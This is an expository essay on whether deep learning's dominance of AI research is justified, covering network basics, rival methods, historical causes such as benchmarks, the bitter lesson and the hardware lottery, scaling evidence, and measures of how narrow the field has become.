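# Is deep learning's dominance of AI research justified? The results, the rivals and the measures

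## What counts as deep learning, and what would justify its dominance?

Deep learning builds artificial intelligence (AI) by training neural networks with many layers, usually by gradient descent on large datasets. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units with adjustable connections. Deep learning became the dominant method in speech and image recognition around 2012, and later in translation and most other work on language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on it, and most AI research now builds on it. Many researchers see this dominance as "an unhealthy monopoly", according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, while others see a method that kept outperforming its rivals.

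Whether deep learning's results justify its share of attention in AI research depends on which results count as deep learning's and on what would count as justification. People in the field disagree about both, often without noticing.

### How a neural network works

Each unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the non-linear function. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reviewed the field for *Nature*, the most popular σ was the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

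Training means finding good weights. For example, a toy network might estimate the price of a house, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, from its number of rooms. It has one hidden neuron feeding one output, and no biases. The weights start as guesses, 0.5 into the hidden neuron and 1 out of it. For a house with two rooms, the hidden neuron computes 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 1 × 1 = 1. The house sold for 3, so the error, measured as half the squared difference, is ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

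For each weight, gradient descent calculates how the error would change if the weight rose slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation does this calculation by working backwards from the output using the chain rule of calculus. Here the error changes with the output at a rate of 1 − 3 = −2. The outgoing weight multiplies a hidden value of 1, so the slope for that weight is −2 × 1 = −2. The incoming weight acts through the outgoing weight (1) and the input (2), so its slope is −2 × 1 × 2 = −4. Both slopes are negative, so both weights should rise. Raising each by 0.1 times the size of its slope brings the incoming weight to 0.9 and the outgoing one to 1.2. The estimate for the same house becomes 2.16, and the error falls from 2 to about 0.35.

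Real training repeats this over many small batches of examples, and engineers then test the network on examples that were not used in training. In 2015, a typical system already had hundreds of millions of weights.

"Deep" refers only to the number of layers. To show why layers matter, LeCun and colleagues used the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may look almost identical. A classifier that only weighs raw pixels cannot tell the dog from the wolf while still grouping the two dogs together. Engineers used to deal with this by designing "features" by hand, which took skill and years of domain knowledge. In a deep network, training produces the features. The first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later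 layers detect parts of objects.

In *Deep Learning for AI*, the lecture that followed their 2018 Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton noted that deep networks often do better on new examples than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. They believe this is because each layer can combine the previous layer's features in many different ways.

The Transformer is a network design introduced in 2017. It represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers, and its central operation, attention, lets each piece use information from the others. The network scores how well a "query" from one position matches a "key" from every other position, scales the scores to sum to 1, and uses them as weights for mixing in information from those positions. In "Anna put the cup down because it was hot", the network can give "cup" most of the weight when it processes "it". A large language model is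 a large network, nearly always a Transformer, that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The prediction stage needs no human labels because the text itself contains the right answers. A foundation model is any network trained once on broad data and then applied to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind.

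### The other families

Symbolic AI covers programs that manipulate explicit facts, rules and logical formulas. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of relying on deep learning alone, attributes symbolic AI's strength to operations over variables in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). A rule such as y = x + 2 holds for every number, including numbers nobody has tried. The weakness of symbolic AI is that somebody usually has to write the rules. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense, now holds more than 25 million rules. A solver is a symbolic program that searches for values satisfying stated constraints. A SAT solver, for instance, looks for a true-or-false setting of a logical formula's variables that makes the whole formula true.

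A probabilistic model describes the ways the data might have arisen and assigns each a probability, which the program revises as evidence comes in. In practice, the modeller has to specify the full range of hypotheses in advance. Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026) contrasts this with neural networks, which don't need the hypotheses specified.

Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions ("is the income above 40,000?") that ends in a prediction. The method is best suited to data in tables.

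Kernel methods compare a new case with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, and predict from a weighted combination of these comparisons. LeCun and colleagues objected that predictors using generic measures of similarity do not generalize far beyond their training examples.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random, retains the best scorers and repeats. It needs a score for each candidate but no gradient, so it can work where gradient descent fails because there is no usable gradient.

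Program search, also called program synthesis, looks for a short program that reproduces a few given examples. Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from a sample or two, works this way.

### Where the line falls

Deep learning includes networks other than Transformers. The convolutional networks that became standard in computer vision, for example, have many layers and apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. If another trained, many-layered network replaced the Transformer, deep learning would be just as dominant, so a researcher who thinks the field has overcommitted to Transformers may have no objection to deep learning.

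Networks trained by evolution are harder to classify. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Stanley, Clune and colleagues (2017) trained deep networks with over four million weights using a genetic algorithm and no gradients. The networks did well at Atari games and at making a simulated humanoid walk. Petersen and Zech define deep learning as the use of deep networks "trained by gradient-based methods", which excludes this work. The 2015 definition by LeCun and colleagues is based on multiple levels of learned representation, which includes it, though the same three scientists mentioned gradients when they described deep learning in their Turing lecture. Using gradients is also not enough to make a program deep learning. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats neural networks as one case of a wider category of programs that a computer can differentiate from end to end, including complex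 ones with branches and data structures.

In MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), Marcus complained, with some grounds, that he had heard "both opposite extremes" from deep learning's defenders. Bengio had told him that deep learning's only commitment was to being neurologically based. Marcus's opponent in the debate, Danny Lange of the software company Unity, was sceptical of trying to mimic the brain and called deep learning "a piece of software".

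Little of today's large-scale training is evolutionary, so that case matters less than AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The tree of possible moves in Go contains about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, too many to examine. AlphaGo's neural networks picked out promising moves and estimated who was winning, while a symbolic procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, explored the lines of play that followed. Three accounts agree on how the program works but differ on which methods deserve the credit. Petersen and Zech call it "deep learning-based". Rothschild counts chess and Go among the victories of connectionism, the older name for the neural-network approach. Marcus calls AlphaGo a merger of two methods, and adds that "deep learning alone produces weaker play".

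In 2019, an OpenAI robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube provoked the same quarrel. Deep reinforcement learning (training a network by reward) controlled the fingers, but Marcus pointed out that a symbolic procedure, Kociemba's algorithm, had worked out which turns to make. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, others replied that the robot could have learned that part too with further training. Perhaps it could have, but the system OpenAI built should not be credited with something it did not learn.

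Marcus's side can also define "hybrid" too broadly. Marcus observes that symbolic tools specify and run virtually all neural networks, but if any symbolic code made a system a hybrid, pure deep learning would not exist and the word "hybrid" would be useless. A better test is to remove the symbolic part, or replace it with something trivial, and measure how much performance drops. AlphaGo is a hybrid by that test, and so is a language model that writes a short Python program to work out a sum and reads off the result, at least for sums it would otherwise get wrong.

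| System | Many-layered network? | How its makers set the weights | Symbolic part that does real work | Is it deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image classifier | Yes | Gradient descent | None | Yes |
| Evolved Atari player | Yes | Genetic algorithm | None | Disputed |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Gradient descent | Tree search | Disputed |
| OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand | Yes | Gradient descent | Kociemba's algorithm | Disputed |
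| Boosted trees | No | No network weights to set | None | No |

The least troublesome definition of deep learning covers all training of many-layered networks, usually but not necessarily by gradient descent, and calls combinations with symbolic methods or explicit search hybrid systems. But this definition is a convention, and choosing a different one changes whether deep learning's dominance looks justified. If every system with an important network inside counts as deep learning, then deep learning gets credit for Go and chess, since Stockfish, the best chess program, also combines a network with a search through possible moves. The rivals then seem to have achieved little, even though search did part of the work. If only networks working by themselves count, deep learning still gets credit for image and speech recognition and most of what chatbots write, but not for Go, and funding research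 on search looks like a much better idea.

The same ambiguity affects a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society. It asked members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and the vast majority said no. How much that counts against deep learning depends on whether a network that calls a calculator is still "alone". AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that when the two debated in Montreal in December 2019, they found common ground on hybrid systems but disagreed over terminology and history. Four days later, according to the event's page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, Marcus answered an earlier post by Bengio with *A research program is not a set of techniques*, and Bengio posted his own definition of deep learning the same day.

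### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls deep learning's dominance justified may mean that the excitement matches the achievements, that deep learning is the best tool for some task, that the next researcher or dollar should go to it, or that it will be enough for all of AI. These claims need different evidence.

To judge whether the excitement is justified, we need to compare dated promises with what was later achieved, and to know what caused the successes. An essay in Communications of the ACM concluded that deep learning's recent successes reveal less about neural networks than about which problems researchers chose and how the world is structured. It noted that the ability of such networks to fit any relationship between inputs and outputs had been textbook knowledge for decades. If the essay is right, the achievements are real, but some of the excitement about neural networks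 is misdirected.

Whether deep learning is the best tool for a task is the easiest of the four questions to settle. Researchers can run it against the strongest alternative on the same data, tune both with equal care, and compare the resources each uses. The answer holds for that task under those conditions and may change under others. A network may win easily with a million labelled examples but lose with five hundred.

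Where the next researcher should go depends on how much one more person would add in this field compared with others. To judge that, we need to know how fast returns fall as a field gets crowded, and how much deep learning's rivals have produced for the effort they received. Such evidence is scarce, because nobody can observe what a neglected method would have yielded with ten times the staff. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The bitter lesson* that methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. His argument is mostly advice about where to put effort. He still gives that advice, and says that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

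The claim that deep learning is sufficient is the boldest and the hardest to test. In *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, published in Communications of the ACM, Bengio said he believes "there are ways to get to human-like reasoning with deep learning architectures", because human brains also use a kind of neural net. Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that other techniques must supplement it. A failure in today's networks is weak evidence against sufficiency, because larger networks may not share it. Marcus gave the example of an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People can use the word as soon as they hear the definition, and he wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions that way. Large language models now learn such definitions easily. Stronger evidence against sufficiency would be a failure that persists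 however much data and computing power developers add, or a mathematical proof that some ability is out of reach. Successes can add support for sufficiency, but even a long run of them does not show that nothing is missing.

Whether a method is the best tool available and whether more researchers should work on it are separate questions. In December 2017 François Chollet, the author of the neural-network library Keras, wrote that deep learning had brought "transformationally better solutions" in vision and speech, but that those problems had since reached diminishing returns. If he was right, deep learning was the best tool for recognising speech, but applying it to speech was a poor use of another researcher's time. In the late 1990s, neural networks were not the best tool available for many tasks, and most machine-learning researchers had given up on them. With hindsight, the field would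 have gained a great deal from a few more people working on them.

AlphaGo shows that deep learning can be the best method for part of a task without being enough for the whole. A trained network was the best available way to evaluate a Go position, but the network alone played worse than the network with search. Marcus took a similar position in 2018, writing that deep learning "is not likely to disappear, nor should it", but that it would not do for everything. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the whole argument is a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she says. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." That is a good rule for choosing a tool, but it is less help to a funder deciding which tools people should spend the next ten years inventing.

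## How did deep learning come to dominate, and was it on merit?

For most of its history, deep learning was a minority interest. It took over AI research within about a year of winning a single image-recognition contest in 2012, using ideas that were more than twenty years old. It won by a wide margin, on a measure that its competitors had accepted. But it could compete only because the video-game industry had created a mass market for the kind of chip it needed, so some people think it won fairly and others think it was lucky. There is fairly good evidence on why deep learning won in 2012, but much weaker evidence on what its rivals would have achieved with the same money, data and computing power.

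### From rival camps to a common scoreboard

AI became a research field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024), draws on archives and 45 interviews to reconstruct what followed. Most of the founders agreed that a thinking machine would manipulate symbols, but they agreed on little else. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate the way people solve problems. John McCarthy, at Stanford, wanted machines to reason by strict logic. Marvin Minsky, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, left symbols aside and built the perceptron, a neural network with one layer of adjustable weights.

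The symbolic camps had the money. ARPA, the US military research agency that later became DARPA, gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, worth more than $20 million in 2023. For the next three decades it sent two to three million dollars a year to leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, with few conditions. Some of those researchers also helped the agency plan what to fund. Their programs did well on toy problems such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so success on toy problems rarely carried over to larger ones.

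Neural networks lost their place in the field after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. The book proved that a perceptron cannot solve some very simple problems. The standard example is detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, where each x is 1 if that input is on and 0 if it is off. It must output yes for either input alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. It must output no when both are off, so b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero too, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

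A network with a hidden layer can solve this problem easily, but there was no widely known way to train one until David Rumelhart and his collaborators popularised backpropagation in 1986. Koch and Peterson also describe the attack as partly personal, because Minsky felt threatened by Rosenblatt's publicity and disliked the lack of rigour in his work. So the first defeat of neural networks was only partly on merit.

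Symbolic AI collapsed in its turn in the late 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, which draw conclusions from hand-written if-then rules. These worked for narrow jobs, such as deciding which loans a bank customer could get, but experts had to write down every relevant fact. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written down that men cannot have such a disease.

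By then, DARPA was trying a different way of funding research. Speech recognition had received little money since 1969, when John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a competition. Each team would run its program on recordings it hadn't used before, and DARPA would count the words transcribed correctly. The winner would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. Koch and Peterson trace benchmarking in AI back to this proposal.

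Charles Wayne, another programme manager, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as produced by a hidden sequence of states, such as the sounds in a word. Engineers use recordings to estimate how often one state follows another and what each tends to sound like, and the program then looks for the most probable words. The method dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry. The hidden Markov model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the next year, when DARPA invited five more teams.

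Neither entry was a deep network. The contests showed that statistics learned from data could beat rules written by experts, which strengthened the case for every statistical method.

### Twenty years of competition, then AlexNet

Benchmarks spread from speech to translation, document search and computer vision, and for about two decades no method led for long. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers favoured decision trees and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another, with probabilities attached. In the mid-1990s many switched to support vector machines, kernel methods that separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. More flexible Bayesian models followed in the 2000s. Datasets and computers were small enough that all these methods reached similar accuracy, and fashion strongly influenced which one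 led. Neural networks were also contenders, but training them was slow, often took several attempts and did not guarantee the best weights.

In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, could train networks much faster than ordinary processors. In the same decade, the ImageNet project paid online workers to label pictures, producing a dataset of 1.3 million images, far larger than any academics had used before.

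AlexNet, a deep network trained on GPUs, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which did not use deep learning. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size. According to Koch and Peterson, LeNet had three hidden layers and 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, went back to LeNet in 2022, he wrote that "Everything reads remarkably familiar, except it is smaller."

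From 2013, publications on neural networks rose sharply while publications on other methods stayed flat. Koch and Peterson explain this by saying that other kinds of model could not use GPUs or large datasets to the same extent. Much depends on that claim, but they don't test it. It is plausible for support vector machines, which in their textbook form compare every pair of training examples, and 1.3 million images make about 845 billion pairs. But Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had published a more efficient way to train such machines in 2007, so this obstacle could be at least partly overcome. Once networks were winning, few people had a reason to find out how far that method could go.

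### Sutton's argument from computing power

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for merit. Sutton argues that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but over periods longer than a typical research project, so researchers who want results within a few years build in their own knowledge of the problem. In his account, this always helps in the short run, but in the long run it reaches a plateau and even gets in the way, because it complicates the system and takes up researchers' time. The breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that improve with more computing, of which he names two, search and learning.

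Sutton's argument depends on its third step, that built-in knowledge limits how well a system scales. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a plain one with ten times the computing power, and a fixed budget buys twice as much computing every two years. The plain program catches up in under seven years, but only if the expert program gains nothing from the extra computing. If both improve at the same rate, the expert program stays ahead for good. Sutton supports the third step with four cases.

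In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features.

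The 1997 chess program made little use of learning, and hidden Markov models are not neural networks, so Sutton's argument supports whatever method scales best with computing. That favours deep learning only until a logical or probabilistic method is found that improves faster as computing grows.

The evidence is also informal. Sutton dates the speech competition to the 1970s, while Koch and Peterson, who interviewed people who ran and entered the contests, place the decisive ones in 1987 and 1988. The date makes little difference to his lesson. A bigger problem is that he picked cases where general methods won, and nobody has counted the cases where they did not. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, contrasts Sutton with Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, who think that reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions requires built-in assumptions that scale does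 not supply. It finds that both sides have relied mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations.

One result in that review bears directly on the third step. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks that predict the forces between atoms, some of which had the relevant symmetries built in. (If you rotate a molecule, the forces rotate with it.) The networks with built-in symmetries kept their advantage as scale grew. So at least one kind of human knowledge still helps at scale, and Sutton partly concedes this when he credits modern vision systems with using "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". The result counts against a strict reading of the bitter lesson, but not against deep learning, since all the systems compared were neural networks.

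*Epistemic Compression* (2026) accepts the lesson only where data are plentiful and conditions are stable. It argues that simple methods that encode expert knowledge do better where data are noisy and conditions keep shifting, because extra computing just fits more of the noise. This limit is reasonable, but it does not undercut the wins in speech and vision, where data were plentiful.

Other writers mostly object to how readers have interpreted the essay. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, disputes the popular version, "Scale Is All You Need". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees with Sutton that methods which scale tend to beat methods based on expert knowledge, but still recommends specialised systems, because a system can specialise in a task without anyone hand-coding knowledge about it. Both positions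 are compatible with Sutton's essay, since accepting the bitter lesson does not commit anyone to ever-larger general-purpose networks.

### The hardware lottery and lock-in

Sutton treats computing as a single quantity that keeps getting cheaper. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, points out that computing comes in different kinds, and that the cheap kind suits some ideas better than others. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

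Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time. She dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and LeCun used it to train convolutional networks in 1989. But neural networks weren't widely accepted until the 2010s. Training one is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which a chip can split into many small calculations and do at once. The general-purpose processors of the time ran instructions mostly in sequence and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Special chips for neural networks existed around 1990, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them.

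Gamers' spending funded the development of GPUs, which let researchers train neural networks with far fewer processors. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered as well. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to know LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logic but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helps explain why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long. In the same period, Japan's Fifth Generation project and others built expensive hardware for logic programming. The Japanese project helped persuade DARPA to put $1 billion into its own computing programme.

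Hooker's history also contains evidence that merit mattered. Symbolic AI won an earlier lottery, with its own languages, its own machines and most of the funding, yet it lost to statistical methods once DARPA began scoring systems' performance. The contest was not fair by today's standards, because the computers had so little power, but it is hard to argue that symbolic AI lost for lack of support.

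Hooker offers capsule networks as a warning about the present. They are meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts fit together into wholes. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips, which engineers have tuned for large matrix multiplications. Capsule networks might have been a dead end anyway, but a researcher who has only AI chips cannot easily find out. Because they are a form of deep learning, the lottery can also narrow the choice of networks within deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips designed around Transformers, which may hold back text diffusion models, another kind of network for generating text.

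*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is still in development, which would help create a market for it, or design algorithms and hardware together. But according to Hooker, a new chip in 2020 typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. Manufacturers prefer to design chips for calculations that they know customers will still be doing when the chip is finished, which for now means matrix multiplication.

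Lock-in is a related idea from economics. A technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, because they develop skills, tools and compatible products. A lucky early lead can then determine which technology everyone uses, whatever its merits. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) applies this idea to deep learning, drawing on the work of Brian Arthur and of Paul David, whose 1985 example was the QWERTY keyboard.

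For example, suppose method A is worth 10 to each researcher who uses it, plus 0.1 for every other user, since users write shared software and collect data. Method B is worth 12, plus the same 0.1 for every other user. If A happens to have 30 users before B appears, a newcomer gets 13 from A and 12 from B, and chooses A. So does everyone who comes later. Once all 100 researchers in the field use A, each gets about 20. If they had all chosen B, each would have got about 22, but nobody gains by switching alone.

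Klinger and colleagues think deep learning entered such a loop once GPUs made it practical, with success attracting investment that paid for more data and computing, which brought more success. The way the field measures success may strengthen the loop. In the 1990s, many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learn from little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced those plots. A later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and the networks are so opaque that they are difficult to judge in any other way.

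### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When should the leading method change? | What would a rival achieve with equal investment? |
|---|---|---|
| Merit, as Sutton argues | When computing becomes cheap enough for a more general method to overtake | It would fall further behind as computing grows, unless it also scales through search or learning |
| Hardware lottery, as Hooker argues | When hardware or software changes, even if the ideas do not | It might catch up or win, given chips and software that suit it |
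| Lock-in, as David and Arthur describe it | Rarely, because a challenger starts without the leader's accumulated investment | It might win, if enough people switched together |

Lock-in is a poor explanation for deep learning's rise in 2012, because the established methods in computer vision were not neural networks, and researchers dropped them within a couple of years. Hidden Markov models had displaced hand-written rules in much the same way. Lock-in could still explain why deep learning has remained dominant since then.

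Sutton's and Hooker's accounts both fit what happened in 2012, when neural networks, an old idea, won because computers had become powerful enough to train them. They disagree about whether to call this merit. Sutton thinks a method is good if it makes good use of cheap computing. Hooker argues that neural networks suited one kind of chip, which was cheap because people liked video games. If some other product had made a different kind of chip cheap, a different method might have won.

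I think deep learning came to dominate mostly on merit. Users benefit from a method that can turn available hardware into accuracy, and a lead of eleven percentage points is hard to attribute to fashion when the competitors had every incentive to win.

But this verdict covers only what deep learning did with the chips of 2012, not what the losing methods could have done with ten years of the same investment.

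### What if the rivals had had the same investment?

Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Nobody has given a rival method the money, staff and chips that deep learning has received. The closest thing to a test is in language, where researchers gave a much older method as much text as a neural network gets.

An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting. If "put the cup" occurs 200 times in a collection of text, and "down" comes next in 120 of those cases, the model gives "down" a probability of 120/200, or 0.6. The "n" is the length of the sequences it counts, so a 5-gram model looks at the previous four words. Such models were already very large in 2007, when Brants, Popat and colleagues counted 5-grams in two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. The term "large language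 model" in their title did not refer to a neural network.

Longer sequences were impractical because the table of counts grows almost exponentially with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) replaced the table with a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the program can count them by finding the first and last. It can then find the longest ending of the prompt that appears anywhere in the text and look at what came next. The team indexed five trillion tokens in total. Indexing 1.4 trillion of them took about two days on one machine, without GPUs.

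One test used a collection of 360 billion tokens, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. The unlimited model gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same text. When at least the last 15 tokens of the prompt appeared in the collection, the unlimited model was right more than 75% of the time.

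Liu and colleagues also mixed its predictions with those of neural networks and measured the result by perplexity. A perplexity of 1 is perfect, and 10 is like guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Adding counts from 1.8 trillion tokens improved the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, from 4.65 to 3.95. The 13-billion-parameter version with counts reached 4.42, better than the largest version without them.

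In preliminary experiments on writing text, however, adding the counts sometimes made the neural network's output worse, because the count model would suggest an irrelevant word and the text that followed would go wrong. For example, given "The capital of Burkina Faso, which I visited in 2019, is", the longest ending that occurs in the collection might be "in 2019, is", and what usually follows that phrase has nothing to do with capitals. A neural network can use the earlier words even if it has never seen the sentence.

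So data alone does not explain deep learning's success in language. A counting model with a comparable amount of text is a useful supplement to a neural network but a poor replacement for one. This is some evidence for merit, but n-grams are about the simplest rival, and the comparison is little evidence about probabilistic or symbolic methods. The two approaches had also received far from equal effort. The jump from 29% to 47% came from a better way of counting the same text, seventeen years after the work of Brants and colleagues. Others had proposed similar data structures by 2010, but only for much smaller collections. If a small team could improve such an old method that much, other neglected methods may have room for improvement too.

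A second line of evidence is how methods respond to scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing language models needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the gains came from. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a memory as it goes, and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same error.

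The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap grows because the Transformer improves faster as computing increases. If a network's avoidable error falls in proportion to C<sup>−α</sup>, where C is the computing used, then a method with a larger α has a growing advantage. With exponents of 0.10 and 0.08, for instance, its efficiency advantage grows in proportion to C<sup>0.2</sup>, so a millionfold increase in computing multiplies the advantage by about 16.

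Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers increased efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between network size and amount of data multiplied it by another 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the gain the researchers could account for, on a logarithmic scale. They also tested many smaller improvements made to Transformers after 2017, which hardly changed the scaling exponent and together multiplied efficiency by less than ten.

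These are long extrapolations from networks with at most 29 million parameters. The researchers found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Both designs are also deep learning, so the experiment cannot show how a Bayesian or symbolic method would scale. But it does help with two questions about neglected rivals.

The first is whether a rival could catch up if more people worked on refining it. Years of refinement improved the efficiency of Transformers by a modest constant factor, while a change of design produced a gain that grew with scale. If other methods behave similarly, a rival that is a thousand times less efficient will not catch up through refinement. It would need a new idea, which more researchers would make more likely but could not guarantee.

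Researchers might also fail to notice a better method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an advantage that grows with scale may be small, or even negative, in a small-scale experiment. A poor result in a small laboratory is therefore weak evidence against a new method, although most new methods that get poor results are no better at larger scale.

Large companies can afford to look for alternatives to deep learning, and a more efficient method would save them a lot of money. Google researchers invented the Transformer, and the industry quickly abandoned LSTMs for it, which is evidence that the field is not locked in. But both are neural networks, and the switch kept the same chips, the same staff and much of the same software. Several researchers at Apple, Google and Microsoft told Koch and Peterson that big companies had made the field more rigid. One at Apple said that adding data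 and computing brings a guaranteed improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable".

Challenging the dominant approach also costs more than it did when AlexNet appeared in 2012. At that time, an outsider could displace the leading methods in computer vision with a public dataset and some graphics cards. By 2020, a single training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, cost an estimated $12 million. If a rival method's advantage appeared only at that scale, someone would have had to spend the money before there was much reason to expect the method to work.

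## How narrow has AI research become?

Methods other than deep learning now make up a small part of AI research, mostly because deep learning grew and they did not. It is less clear whether researchers also study a narrower range of subjects than they used to. The teams that tried to measure this disagree about when AI research started to narrow, and one thinks it is getting broader. Much of the disagreement comes from what they chose to count.

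### How to measure narrowness

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, can also show how unequal research topics are in size. It is 0 when every topic has the same number of papers and approaches 1 when nearly all papers are on one topic out of many. To calculate it, sort the n topics from smallest to largest and call their sizes x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>. Then

G = 2(1·x<sub>1</sub> + 2·x<sub>2</sub> + … + n·x<sub>n</sub>) / (n × total papers) − (n + 1)/n

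Five topics with 20 papers each give a coefficient of 2 × 300/500 − 1.2 = 0. If one topic has 60 papers and the other four have 10 each, the sum in brackets is 400, and the coefficient is 2 × 400/500 − 1.2 = 0.4.

A higher coefficient does not always mean a narrower field. If the field again starts with five topics of 20 papers each, and newcomers open five more topics with two papers each, the number of topics doubles and none of the old ones loses a paper, but the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.41.

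The Gini coefficient also ignores how similar the topics are, which the Rao-Stirling index, Σ p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>d<sub>ij</sub>, takes into account. For every pair of topics, the index multiplies their shares of all papers (p<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>j</sub>) by the distance between them (d<sub>ij</sub>), and adds up the results. This gives the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Suppose half of all papers are about Transformers and half about convolutional networks, and the distance between these topics is 0.2. The index is then 0.1. If the second half were about logical proof instead, at a distance of 0.9 from Transformers, the index would be 0.45, but the Gini coefficient would still be 0.

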